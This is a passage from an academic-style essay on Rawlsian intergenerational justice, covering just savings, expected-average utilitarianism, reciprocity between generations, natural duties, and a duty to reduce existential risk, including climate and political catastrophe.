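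The last two methods differ in what a party can learn from the fact that he exists. Under the second, two of the three positions belong to the lucky outcome, so its probability rises from one half to two thirds, while under the third it remains one half. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, when she wakes, she should put the probability of heads at one half or one third.

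They suspect that the reasoning behind the answer of one third would also justify implausible conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses it to become almost certain, without doing any astronomy, that the universe contains vast numbers of people, simply because he exists. A party who reasoned this way would treat his own existence as evidence that risky plans for a large future population had succeeded.

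### Why repeated choices favour the expected average

Gustafsson and Mogensen choose between the three methods by looking at sequences of choices. In *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, Gustafsson (2019) explains that societies apply principles of justice repeatedly as circumstances change. A principle that looks reasonable for a single choice may leave everybody worse off over a series of choices. He calls a series with this result a "value pump".

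In one example, the first generation can stop at once or go on, and an event has a probability of one half. If it stops, it gets 2 if the event happens and 10 if not. If it goes on and the event does not happen, it gets 11. If it goes on and the event happens, it must then choose between living alone on 3 and living on 7 while producing a second generation that lives on 1.

| Plan | Event happens | Event does not happen |
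|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | First generation gets 2 | First generation gets 10 |
| Go on, then live alone | First generation gets 3 | First generation gets 11 |
| Go on, then produce a second generation | First generation gets 7, second gets 1 | First generation gets 11 |

Under the method that valued saving at 7, producing another generation at the second choice gives an average of 4, which is better than the 3 from living alone. The first generation foresees this choice, so it values going on at *((7 + 11)/2 + 1)/2 = 5*. It values stopping at once at *(2 + 10)/2 = 6*, so it stops. But if it had gone on and then lived alone, it would have had 1 more than by stopping, whether or not the event happened, and the same people would have existed.

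Veiled average utilitarianism fails in a similar example, where it leaves a lone generation with 1 or 17 when that generation could have had 2 or 18.

The expected average avoids this problem. In the table, its value is 4 for the second choice and *(4 + 11)/2 = 7.5* for going on, so the first generation goes on. The event's probability stays at one half however many people exist afterwards, so a better decision at the second choice always makes going on more valuable. Under the other two methods, adding a badly off generation on one branch also reduces the weight of the 11 on the other branch.

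The argument assumes that a generation applies the principle afresh at each choice. If it could commit itself in advance, the first method would recommend going on and living alone, which has a value of 7 under that method. Full compliance would guarantee that later people kept to such a plan. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore need a reason to exclude principles that require societies to choose a whole plan and follow it. The best reason is probably that nobody can plan for every change in circumstances, but this supports their result less firmly than a proof would.

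They also show that an option can have a higher expected average even though every possible generation, if it exists, expects to do worse under it. In their example, one option gives the first generation 6 and the second 2, an average of 4. The other gives an even chance of either two generations with 1 each or a single generation with 9, an expected average of 5. Under this other option, the first generation expects 5 instead of 6, and the second, if it exists, expects 1 instead of 2.

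Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the parties need not mind, because the choice of option also affects which generation they are likely to belong to. Their chance of belonging to the better-off first generation is one half under the first option and three quarters under the second. This is a fair answer, but defenders of veiled average utilitarianism can give it too when Gustafsson and Mogensen raise the same complaint against them. So the case for the expected average depends on the sequences.

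### Objections to average utilitarianism

According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), philosophers often discuss average utilitarianism but rarely endorse it, though Harsanyi defended it. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, set out the standard objections and possible replies.

One objection to average utilitarianism is the "sadistic conclusion". Suppose 100 people each have a wellbeing of 10. Adding one person with a terrible life at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people with decent lives at 5 lowers it to 7.5. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that adding the terrible life is better. Its defenders can deny that negative wellbeing makes sense, because "negative" seems to mean worse than not existing, and their view doesn't commit them to comparing a life with non-existence. But a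 life of constant agony seems bad in itself, whatever one thinks about non-existence.

Another objection is that, if we judge by average wellbeing, whether a couple today should have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A new person with a wellbeing of 6 raises the average if everyone before him averaged 5, and lowers it if they averaged 7. A defender may reply that the Egyptians' happiness is relevant, because a party behind the veil might be an Egyptian, and each added person reduces his chance of being one.

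The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that this avoids only the literal version of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant to it.

The parties also face a practical problem in deciding whom to include in the average. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) considers a version of Sleeping Beauty in which there is one person if a coin lands heads and two copies of her if it lands tails. Each can buy a ticket that pays 1 on tails. If she cares only about the average gain among the copies, she should pay up to 0.5. If she also includes 100 bystanders whom the bet does not affect, the paper's formulas imply that she should pay up to about 0.66. The parties' choice may similarly depend on which early humans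 they count as possible selves, and that boundary is vague.

Another objection to average utilitarianism adapts Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gains so much from resources that utilitarians would have to give him everything. Average utilitarianism implies that, even if everyone in history had a very good life, it would have been better if only one, slightly happier person had ever lived. Gustafsson and Spears note that total utilitarianism has a similar problem if one person can be happy enough to outweigh everyone else.

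They add a new objection that doesn't depend on negative wellbeing or distant strangers. In their example, there are two equally likely states of the world. Ann exists only in the first, always with a wellbeing of 1. Bob exists in both.

| Option | First state | Second state | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A, and an even chance of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for him. Yet A has the higher expected average, because in the second state its average includes Bob but not Ann. The principle therefore favours A, against the interests of the only person the choice affects.

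Gustafsson and Mogensen's general reply to the earlier objections also covers this one. They argue that the parties care only about their own prospects, so moral intuitions about population do not move them. In this example, a party who might be Ann or Bob has a one in two chance of getting 7 under A but only a one in four chance of getting 9 under B, so he has reason to prefer A.

But this explains why the parties would choose the principle without showing that it is just. Rawls used the original position to work out what people's convictions about fairness imply, and was willing to change its design when it gave the wrong results. If the parties would choose against Bob's interests when nobody else stands to gain or lose, that is evidence against the design. Gustafsson and Mogensen concede that the objections may still count against the whole contract method.

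### Whether the parties may use expected utility

Rawls would object to an earlier step, the assumption that the parties maximise expected utility. He agreed that they would prefer average to total utility, because a growing population can raise the total while the average falls very low, and the parties want to secure a minimum share for themselves. He also accepted Harsanyi's argument that maximising expected utility with an equal chance of being anyone means maximising average utility.

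Rawls denied that the parties have objective grounds for assuming equal chances. He thought they would discount probabilities that rest only on a lack of evidence, because the agreement is so important and they want it to look responsible to the descendants who must live with it.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, develops this complaint against the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose parties assume an equal chance of being each person but are cautious about risk. To assign those chances, they must know what social classes each principle would produce and how many people would be in each. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, since it would depend on a society's technology, culture and resources. Principles based on such facts would also no longer apply to people simply as moral persons.

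To choose between savings principles, the parties would need to know even more, including how many generations each principle would lead to and with what probability. Gustafsson and Mogensen stipulate a probability of one half in their second case, but real parties would not know any such probability.

But Gustafsson and Mogensen show that evidential reasoning does not need exact probabilities. The parties could consider a range of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the second case, if a second generation has probability *p*, the expected average from saving is *7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p*. This exceeds 5 only if *p* is above two thirds. Parties who thought that *p* might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 would value saving at 2.8 and refuse to save.

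They would be even more cautious if they also had no idea which generation they were likely to belong to. The lowest value of saving would then be 1, as under the maximin rule, and they would refuse to save even if the second generation were certain to exist, so caution about probabilities brings back the problem of the first generation.

Gustafsson also defends expected utility by arguing that people who depart from it can end up paying for a series of exchanges that leaves them where they started. If he is right, the parties should maximise expected utility once they have probabilities, but his argument does not supply those probabilities. Rawlsians can therefore accept the evidential answer to the zero-saving argument, since that answer depends mainly on full compliance, and still reject the expected average.

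## Whether the duty still rests on reciprocity

Rawls observed that under a just savings principle each generation gives to later generations and receives from earlier ones. The first generations gain hardly anything, while the last, who live when justice no longer requires saving, gain the most and give the least. Pontin finds the background to this observation in Kant, who compared history to a long building project in which earlier generations do the work and only the last one lives in the finished house.

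Rawls also described society as a fair system of cooperation from one generation to the next. He thought cooperation involves reciprocity, meaning terms that benefit everyone from a fair starting point. But it is hard to see how Kant's builders cooperate with the residents on such terms. The parties can use the predecessor test to choose a savings principle, but the test doesn't explain why people outside the thought experiment owe anything to those who can do nothing for them.

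An extreme case helps to compare philosophers' explanations of the duty. Suppose a generation inherited nothing, neither capital nor working institutions, and its members live on 2 units each, which they produce themselves. They can bury their waste at a safe site or at a slightly nearer one, from which it will poison the water in two hundred years and leave people then with half a unit each instead of 2. Nearly everyone would say that they must use the safe site. But they have received nothing to repay, and the people whom the waste would harm can never reward or punish them.

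### Two senses of reciprocity

Gentile and Sacconi distinguish two kinds of reciprocity in Rawls's work. Comparative reciprocity concerns the distribution of goods and is close to actual exchange, in which people compare what they put in with what they get out. Non-comparative reciprocity concerns how citizens relate to one another. It requires institutions to secure the conditions for political and social equality, and citizens to treat one another with respect and what Rawls called civic friendship. Someone too ill ever to work may have little to offer in an exchange, but he and his fellow citizens can still respect one another as equals.

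Most writers on justice between generations understand reciprocity in the comparative sense. Gentile and Sacconi introduce four papers in a special section of *Global Policy* that respond to the limits of exchange. Axel Gosseries refines comparative reciprocity, Christie Hartley relies on non-comparative reciprocity, and Tiziana Andina and Elisabetta Galeotti each look for other foundations.

### Reciprocity passed down the line

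One way to keep the idea of exchange is to let the return go to someone other than the giver. Pontin reads the later Rawls as saying that the present generation saves for the future in return for what its predecessors saved for it. Similarly, a doctor whose teachers trained him for free might train students for free.

This explains why most real societies owe something, since nearly all of them have inherited a great deal. But it gives the wrong answer about the waste, because it implies that people who inherited nothing owe nothing. It also fits badly with Pontin's own view that people must save more if their predecessors squandered what they should have saved, since someone who has borrowed less does not normally owe more.

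Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, describes a kind of indirect reciprocity that depends on what people expect to receive. He first developed it to answer critics who said that Rawls's basic structure could not be a system of cooperation, because it spans generations that cannot reciprocate. Heath replies that a person can receive a benefit from one person and provide one to another. His best-known example is a pay-as-you-go pension, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners.

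Suppose all generations are the same size, and a worker produces 10 units while a retired person produces nothing. Each worker gives 3 units to a retired person, but only if that person contributed when he was working. A worker who contributes lives on 7 units now and 3 in old age, while one who refuses lives on 10 now and nothing later. Most people would rather contribute, so the scheme continues, even though the retired person a worker supports never gives him anything back.

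This is an example of what game theorists call the folk theorem. Self-interested people can sustain cooperation if it has no known end and they can withhold its benefits from anyone who cheats. Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) applies the idea to saving. If younger people refuse to cooperate with older people who have depleted society's resources, depleting those resources becomes irrational. Heath stresses that this result follows from self-interest and requires no obligation to posterity.

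In the same article, Heath answers the philosopher Kevin Sauvé, who had objected that if each generation saves only when earlier ones have saved, none will ever begin. In Heath's model, people have a reason to save because of how younger people will respond, so even a generation that inherited nothing can have reason to save.

Threats can also pass between people who never meet. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) gives the example of a man, his daughter and his nephew. The daughter can count on the nephew's care in her old age only if he has 10,000 pounds. If her father does not set that sum aside for the nephew, she will save her money for her own old age instead of spending it on her father's care. This leaves the father worse off if his care would cost more than 10,000 pounds. The nephew can therefore "in a sense" punish him, even if the two are never alive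 at the same time.

Brandstedt accepts that Heath's argument holds for schemes that already exist but doubts that it extends much further. Once a pension scheme is running, each worker gains by keeping it going. No comparable mechanism repays people who cut their greenhouse gas emissions, so narrow self-interest gives them no reason to start.

Pensions are also a misleading model for saving because they are much easier to start. The first pensioners receive 3 units without having paid in, while the first savers must save without having received anything from an earlier generation. Heath's later account partly solves this problem. Workers can invest their surplus in capital goods that make younger people more productive, and the younger people can repay them with interest. Heath estimates that workers in rich countries give up only about a fifth of their earnings and can expect around 18 years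 of retirement in return. But his account covers only investments that yield a return within the saver's lifetime, the same limit that Phelps and Riley found.

Reciprocity is hard to apply even to pensions when generations differ in size. If four workers support each pensioner, a pension of 3 units costs each worker 0.75. If the next generation has only two workers per pensioner, each pays 1.5 for the same pension and may not get a larger one in return. According to Gentile and Sacconi, Gosseries argues that apparent reciprocity between young and old is really a relation between the same people at different stages of life, so he compares birth cohorts over time instead of age groups. Galeotti thinks population change makes comparative reciprocity unworkable and proposes that everyone should have enough at each stage of life. Under this proposal, the young would get more generous support because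 early deprivation can leave lasting "scarring effects".

In the waste case, indirect reciprocity could restrain the generation only through a very long chain of threats. If the generation used the nearer site, its children would have to refuse to support it in old age, because they expected their own children to refuse to support them if they failed to do so, and so on for two centuries. Each refusal might be rational if everybody expected this, but if nobody did, nobody would refuse, and the generation could use the nearer site unpunished. The folk theorem allows both outcomes. It can show that a practice of protecting later people would be stable, but not that people who lack the practice act unjustly.

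Cormack, who also defends indirect reciprocity, points out that later people can affect the dead by honouring or blackening their reputations and by continuing or abandoning their projects. This gives a generation with lasting projects a reason not to ruin its successors, but the reason is that ruining them would harm its own interests. People without such projects would still be free to use the nearer site.

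A better reply for defenders of reciprocity is that it governs how people share the benefits of cooperation, while the ban on ruining people has a different basis. Cormack himself holds that living people have humanitarian obligations to future generations because future people will have rights, and he reserves reciprocity for questions of distribution. This view gives the right answer about the waste, but then the most serious duty to later generations does not rest on reciprocity.

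### Society as cooperation across time

Anja Karnein argued in 2022 that people who never coexist can cooperate directly. According to *Can non-overlapping generations engage in conflict with each other?*, she thinks they do so when they responsively pursue shared aims for mutual advantage, and her main example is a cathedral built over many generations.

The cathedral example makes giving to later generations seem less one-sided. Later masons need the foundations that earlier masons laid, and the earlier masons need later ones to finish the building. Just institutions may be similar. People who want a fair legal system to last have an interest in what their successors do with it, even if they gain no income from it.

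Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *How should relational egalitarians think of social relations?*, rejects Karnein's account as an answer to the problem of temporal distance. He argues that relational egalitarians, who think justice is about people relating to one another as equals, face a dilemma in explaining which relations count as social. They must include only relations that plausibly give rise to duties of justice and exclude only those that plausibly do not.

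The cathedral example shows how hard it is to say what counts as cooperation. If responding to a shared aim is enough, a chess player who improves an opening from the 1850s is cooperating with its inventor, but it would be odd to say that justice governs their relation. If cooperation requires people to adjust to one another, the first masons were not cooperating with the last, because they could not respond to anything the last masons did.

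The generation in the waste case has inherited no cathedral and no institutions, so it has no earlier effort to respond to. It could begin a project for its successors, but if it doesn't, it shares no aim with them and breaks no terms of cooperation by poisoning their water. This result assumes that duties of justice depend on an existing practice such as cooperation, which Reglitz argues against in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice*.

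Karnein's defenders could reply that living in a society, unlike building a cathedral, is not optional. Rawls thought that people must work out fair terms for the society they find themselves in, whether or not they chose to join it. This reply works well for a country with courts and schools that it expects to hand on. It works less well for the people in the waste case, who would need some reason to regard their successors as members of the same society before they had built anything in common.

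Andina starts from a single political community of past, present and future generations. Gentile and Sacconi report that she considers reciprocity unsuitable for acts that affect people who have no say in them, and replaces it with what she calls vertical justice. Past generations act through the laws and institutions they left behind, and present generations make decisions. Future generations cannot act, but they supply a standard by which the living can judge those decisions. Andina's account describes the duty well, but it depends on the unargued premise that later people belong to the community, which a selfish generation would deny.

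Hartley starts from the non-comparative reciprocity that citizens owe to their contemporaries, without claiming that distant generations literally work together. In her view, citizens of a liberal democracy are trying to create and maintain a community of mutual respect, in which each recognises what Rawls called a person's "inviolability founded on justice". They expect later people to inherit this project and know that those people will have the same inviolability. They cannot remain faithful to the project if they ignore what their policies do to the people who must carry it on.

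Mutual respect explains the duty in the waste case better than exchange does, because the duty then does not depend on what the generation inherited. If its members respect one another as equals, they cannot consistently treat the people who will drink the water as though their interests did not matter.

It is less clear whom they wrong by doing so. If they owe the duty only to their contemporaries, they could all release one another from it by agreeing to use the nearer site. Hartley could reply that their agreement cannot remove the inviolability of people who are not party to it. That seems right, but then the duty depends on the moral status of future people, and reciprocity among the living mainly helps them recognise it.

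### A natural duty of justice

Rawls distinguished obligations, which people acquire through voluntary acts such as making promises, from natural duties, which they have regardless of what they have agreed to. Forster's *Rawlsian Justice* (2019) cites Rawls's remark that a promise not to kill someone is normally "ludicrously redundant", because people already have a duty not to kill. Rawls's natural duties include duties not to harm others, to help people in need and to uphold justice.

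The natural duty of justice requires people to support the just institutions that already exist and apply to them, and to help establish just institutions where none exist, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice. The generation in the waste case has no institutions to support, but it still has the duty to help establish them. People who live on half a unit each with poisoned water probably can't run courts and schools, and walking slightly farther to spare them this is a small burden. The duty concerns whoever lives at that time, so it doesn't matter that the choice of site may affect which people are born.

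In *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, Paden bases saving on the sense of justice that people in the original position would have. He regards future generations as outsiders to whom nonideal theory applies. The living owe them the help they need to become members of a just society.

This fits the structure of Rawls's principle well, because saving can stop once outsiders can run just institutions and no longer need that help. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls later compared just saving with the duty to assist poor societies abroad. Neither duty requires recipients to have given anything first.

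David Heyd also gives up reciprocity, but he doubts that a duty of justice can replace it. His *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009) argues that a contract cannot determine who falls within the scope of justice. Principles for sharing goods between generations depend on how many people there will be and who they are, and no agreement behind a veil of ignorance can settle that. Arrhenius and Andersson's *Contractualism and Future Generations* compares the question of whom a contract must include with the boundary problem in democratic theory. A people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote.

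Heyd therefore thinks that, in Rawls's theory, justice for later people is valuable, but the living do not owe it to them as a matter of justice. People have reason to care whether just institutions survive, much as they do with other valuable things. He appeals to a solidarity with the future that arises because people identify with those who will follow them, and he accepts that this identification is contingent.

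The contingency of solidarity is a serious weakness in the waste case. A generation that inherited no traditions and struggles to feed itself may feel no solidarity with people two centuries away, and it would be strange if its indifference made the nearer site acceptable. Heyd's argument about identity also does not rule out a duty. Brandstedt distinguishes a duty owed to future people from a duty regarding them. A builder can have a duty to make a staircase safe for its future users without knowing who they will be or how many.

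Rawls's own method raises a harder problem for the natural duty. He thought that the parties in the original position choose the natural duties along with the principles for institutions. But contemporaries who care only about their own shares, and who would refuse to save, would also refuse a duty to walk further for the sake of later people, because they would get nothing for even that small effort. The natural duty therefore cannot replace the predecessor test as long as the same parties have to choose it.

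Rawls could apply the predecessor test to natural duties as well as to saving. The parties would want earlier generations to have kept poison out of the water. Alternatively, a defender could say, as Forster does, that people have these duties before any agreement. Forster holds that the duties to protect and aid the weak override whatever the parties agree. This departs from Rawls, but it seems closer to what most people believe, since hardly anyone thinks that the wrongness of poisoning strangers depends on what self-interested parties would have chosen.

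### Impartiality before reciprocity

Forster argues that Rawls was mistaken to give reciprocity priority. He thinks the veil of ignorance is mainly meant to make the parties impartial, so their date of birth should not influence their choice. He cites Brian Barry, who thought that if Rawls's theory was a theory of reciprocity, it could not be saved as an account of justice between generations.

Young children cannot bargain or understand what an exchange involves, but adults clearly have duties of justice towards them. Forster thinks future people are at least as vulnerable as children, who may one day have power over their parents. He therefore adds vulnerability to Rawls's circumstances of justice, so that being at someone else's mercy becomes a reason for justice to apply.

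He also argues that a contract need not benefit everyone who contributes to it. Each party must give something, but the contributions may go to a third person. If three sisters agree to pay into a fund for their niece, each is bound to pay even though none of the sisters will get the money back.

Forster's view easily explains why burying the waste carelessly is wrong. The duty doesn't depend on what the generation inherited, and it is stronger because the people downstream are helpless.

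One objection is that impartiality may require too much. Without reciprocity's limit on sacrifice, early generations may again have to save the enormous amounts that Ramsey's utilitarian model required. Gentile and Sacconi add that Rawls thought people naturally tend, from childhood, to return what others do for them, and that he preferred to rely on this tendency because a theory that depends on widespread sympathy requires much more of people.

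The worry about motivation affects whether people will do their duty, but it does not show that they have no duty. As for excessive sacrifice, an impartial choice need not be altruistic. An assembly of all generations would be impartial even if each member wanted only the largest share for himself, because no member would know when he lived. If its members followed the maximin rule, they would forbid the nearer site, since the worst-off generation would get 2 units if they forbade it and half a unit if they allowed it. The same rule would still lead them to reject saving.

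Impartiality therefore gives a much firmer basis for not ruining later people than for enriching them. How much each generation should save is a further question, and something like reciprocity is still useful in answering it. Gentile and Sacconi describe the predecessor test as a hypothetical symmetry between generations, which requires no repayment. They also report Heyd's objection that the real relation stays unequal, because later people cannot correct the injustice if an earlier generation fails to comply.

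That objection is decisive if the symmetry is supposed to make the generations partners in an exchange, but much weaker if the symmetry only measures a fair share of a duty that people already have. The generation in the waste case might then have a good excuse for saving nothing, since it inherited nothing and is very poor, but it would have no such excuse for using the nearer site.

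## From saving to catastrophic risk

The people in the waste case knew that the nearer site would poison the water. Most of the worst dangers one generation creates for another are less certain. A government may build nuclear weapons that nobody ever fires, and a laboratory may keep a deadly virus for decades without an accident. A savings principle fixes how much a generation must hand on, but it does not limit the risk of disaster that the generation may impose on later ones.

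In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) point out that Rawls knew about the danger of nuclear war but never discussed existential risk. He seems to have expected later generations to be better off than earlier ones, so his account of saving doesn't consider what follows if they are much worse off. Porter and Gibbons define an existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and use what Rawls called the two moral powers. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. Extinction would destroy that ability, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny.

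### The argument for a duty to reduce risk

Porter and Gibbons argue that Rawls's parties would require each generation to reduce existential risk, although he never said so. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The parties may choose only principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that endangered its existence.
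3. Just institutions need living people, and people can use their moral powers only if they are alive and not permanently oppressed.
4. The parties know that some existential risks are real. They do not know which generation they belong to, and they may not count a harm for less because it comes later.
5. So they would want every generation to do what it reasonably can to reduce these risks.

The first premise is the predecessor test, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth relies on Rawls's rule that the parties may use any well-established general fact. Porter and Gibbons think these facts include the risks of asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They treat the risk from AI with the wrong values as disputed, but the parties can see that the overall danger is serious without a complete list of risks.

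Porter and Gibbons derive only "a duty of some kind" and do not say how much a generation must give up to fulfil it, though they rank the duty highly. Rawls placed the savings principle below liberty and fair opportunity, but he also mentioned a principle, prior to all the others, that requires a society to meet the basic needs people must satisfy before they can use their liberties. A catastrophe would leave those needs unmet, so the parties would have a reason to treat protection against it as more urgent than saving.

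The appeal to basic needs works better for large risks than for small ones. Someone who faces a one in six chance of dying in a war can fairly say that he lacks basic security. He cannot fairly say this if he faces only a one in a billion chance of dying when a star explodes, and he may then reasonably care more about his freedom of speech. Somewhere between these cases, the risk becomes too small for protection from it to take priority over liberty, but the principle of basic needs does not specify where.

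Porter and Gibbons also offer an argument based only on the interests of the current generation. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the total existential risk over the next century at roughly one in six. Even a tenth of that risk would give people alive now a strong interest in reducing it. This gives the parties a reason to protect themselves without the predecessor test, but only against disasters that might strike in their own lifetimes.

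### Whether the duty weakens the case for democracy

Rawls's first principle guarantees everyone an equal right to vote and to hold office. Porter and Gibbons think, more controversially, that the parties have a significant reason to drop this guarantee, though perhaps not a decisive one.

They doubt that democracies are good at preventing existential catastrophes. Learning about politics takes time and a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most voters remain ignorant of basic political facts, let alone the computer science needed to understand dangers from AI. Voters also lose little by holding irrational beliefs, and some would lose friends by giving them up. Politicians want to win the next election, so they favour policies with visible early benefits and leave the burdens to people who cannot yet vote.

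Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system. They imagine a man who must bet on several horse races within minutes and sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. He has not seen the other horses, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. The parties have similar grounds for doubt, so they should let societies try other systems, such as giving more power to well-informed citizens or choosing legislators by lot. The rest of Rawls's principles, including liberty of conscience and the difference principle, would stay in force, so an ordinary dictatorship would still be unjust.

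Existing democracies mostly do better than existing dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons accept this, but reply that some untried liberal system might do better than either. That is possible, but it would be hard to show by experiment. As they admit, a society can't wait for an extinction to find out which system deals with it best. It would have to judge each system by how well it handled other complex, long-term problems, and that might take several generations.

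Rawls's priority of liberty raises another difficulty. He allows unequal liberty only if it benefits those who have less, and only if they would accept it in return for better protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons believe their proposal can meet this condition, since people who die in a catastrophe lose every liberty. But they would have to show that unequal political power makes catastrophe less likely, and they claim only that it might. Rawls also counted the political liberties as basic partly because he thought groups without the vote are likely to lose their other rights, so citizens who gave up the vote would be exchanging a protection known to work for an untested one.

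Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty is that it supports self-respect, because a law that gives everyone the same vote publicly treats them as equals. Porter and Gibbons leave open whether this argument outweighs theirs, but they deny that unequal political power would insult anyone's moral status. They compare such power with judicial review, which gives judges a power that other citizens lack and which Rawls thought could be just. The comparison seems fair for legislators chosen by lot, because every citizen has the same chance of selection. It is less convincing for extra votes, because a man who failed the qualifying test would know that the law counted his neighbour's judgement for more than his own.

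A Rawlsian could also leave the problem to the people who write the constitution, who might appoint an ombudsman for future generations or create a chamber of randomly chosen members to focus on long-term dangers. Porter and Gibbons doubt that such reforms would do enough, because voters would remain ignorant and irrational. But a society can give an expert agency the power to stop dangerous research without taking away anyone's vote. The case for reducing existential risk does not depend on their argument against requiring democracy.

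### Climate change and political catastrophe

McLaughlin (2024) says in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that writers on climate justice have generally avoided the term "existential risk". But Piroli and Ali, in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, apply Rawls to a closely related danger. They argue that today's institutions have a duty of justice to prevent a future "political catastrophe", a term they take from the political theorist Ross Mittiga. He defines it as scarcity so extreme that people can meet their own basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs.

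For Rawls, the goal of saving is to secure the conditions for just institutions, and Piroli and Ali apply this goal to the climate. If climate change dried out farmland and flooded coasts, moderate scarcity could become extreme, and people might be unable to cooperate on fair terms even if they wanted to. Because the duty to prevent this concerns institutions, it does not depend on which people will live under them, so the non-identity problem does not arise in its usual form.

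Piroli and Ali think Rawls too readily assumed that manufactured goods could replace natural resources. If a society pushed the climate past a tipping point, the damage would be irreversible, and extra capital would be a poor substitute for a stable climate. This is a good reason to set limits on risk separately from a savings rate, even when both serve the same institutions.

Piroli and Ali also disagree with Mittiga about democracy. He holds that governments must secure people's safety first, and may suspend some democratic procedures and individual rights if that is the only way to avert political catastrophe. Piroli and Ali answer that this priority would be hard to confine to emergencies, because a government could usually make people somewhat safer by restricting their freedom. They accept that a democracy may limit one basic liberty to protect others, as many did when they restricted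 movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. They think a democracy may restrict private jets or short domestic flights on the same grounds, without giving up its democratic procedures.

Piroli and Ali also make the practical argument that climate policies are unlikely to last without wide consent, because they change how people travel, heat their homes and earn their living. France introduced a carbon tax at a single rate for everyone in 2017 and abandoned it in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests. Piroli and Ali conclude that governments should share the costs more fairly and stop the richest people from turning wealth into political influence, which some use to delay climate action.

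Porter and Gibbons mainly blame voters for neglect of the future, whereas Piroli and Ali put more of the blame on inequality. Both may be partly right, but their remedies conflict. Giving more power to a small, well-informed group would help if ignorance were the main obstacle, but could make things worse if wealthy people gained control of it. The French example also shows that a policy may need public support even when its designers understand the problem. This supports Piroli and Ali on policies that require millions of people to change their habits, but it is less relevant to a danger that a few laboratories could prevent.

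### The view of those who survive

The argument for a duty to reduce risk also depends on its second premise, that no generation would want its predecessors to have endangered it. Only people who exist can say what they wanted from their predecessors, so this premise is less obvious than it looks.

Suppose a generation builds a new energy source that has a 10 percent chance of making everyone sterile and will otherwise give all later generations cheap power. If everyone becomes sterile, nobody is born who could complain, and if not, later people may well be glad that their predecessors took the chance. Every generation that applies the predecessor test finds that humanity survived all earlier gambles of this kind.

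If ten generations each take an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid it is only about 35 percent. If an eleventh generation exists, its members will see only successes in the record. They could work out from the physics that their ancestors had been reckless, but the parties in the original position care about their share of primary goods, and the recklessness did not reduce this generation's share.

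Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties treat their own existence as certain. The parties then do not approve of the gamble out of gratitude for being born, but they can still be glad of the cheap power. Their certainty may even strengthen the objection, since it leaves them no reason to fear a failure that would have prevented their birth.

Full compliance partly answers this, because a principle that let earlier generations gamble also lets a party's own generation gamble. If failure would kill the gamblers, he has to weigh his own 10 percent chance of death against the gains he inherits. But he ignores the risks that earlier generations survived, and if failure would only leave his own generation childless, he may ignore the risk it takes too.

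Another answer is that people can be wronged by a gamble that turns out well for them, as a drunk driver wrongs his passengers even if he gets them home safely. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines people who choose trivial benefits for themselves over preventing climate change from harming people two thousand years later. A later generation happens to solve the problem, so the harm never occurs. Floris argues that the first group still wronged those distant people by ignoring their claims when making the choice.

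This explains why gratitude does not justify a gamble, but it does not easily fit Rawls's method. The parties compare shares of primary goods, and someone who is wronged but not harmed has no fewer of these. It is also less clear that the answer covers the risk of sterility. The driver's passengers could have died, but the people who enjoy the cheap power were never in danger of losing lives they already had. Floris gives future people claims now because they are "expected persons", who are sufficiently likely to exist. A gamble that was very likely to prevent their birth might therefore weaken the claims that should count against it.

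### Three kinds of catastrophe

Whether the survivors' view defeats the second premise depends on whether the catastrophe kills people or prevents them from being born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, people can affect which of their contemporaries exist only by affecting who survives. In decisions about the future, they can also prevent people from ever being born. Both reduce the number of people who live, but only people who are killed lose anything.

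If humanity goes extinct before any successors are born, we cannot use the predecessor test to condemn this on behalf of later people, because there are none. Extinction may still be terrible for those alive at the time. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, allow that failing to prevent it might be unjust to present people, but find it hard to see how anyone could owe future people a duty to bring them into existence. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, holds that extinction might be bad without being unjust, because it would be unjust to nobody. If that is right, the test has not missed an injustice, and the objection to ending humanity must come from a part of morality other than justice.

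Suppose that a generation builds a machine that will run safely for a hundred years and may then kill everyone. The people alive at that time will have made plans and had children. They would not have wanted their predecessors to build it unless the benefits outweighed the risk. A party behind the veil of ignorance knows that he is alive now, but not whether now is the year when the machine may fail. He can infer from his existence that earlier dangers did not prevent his birth, but not that he will survive this one. The test therefore applies to deferred extinction even though nobody will be left to complain.

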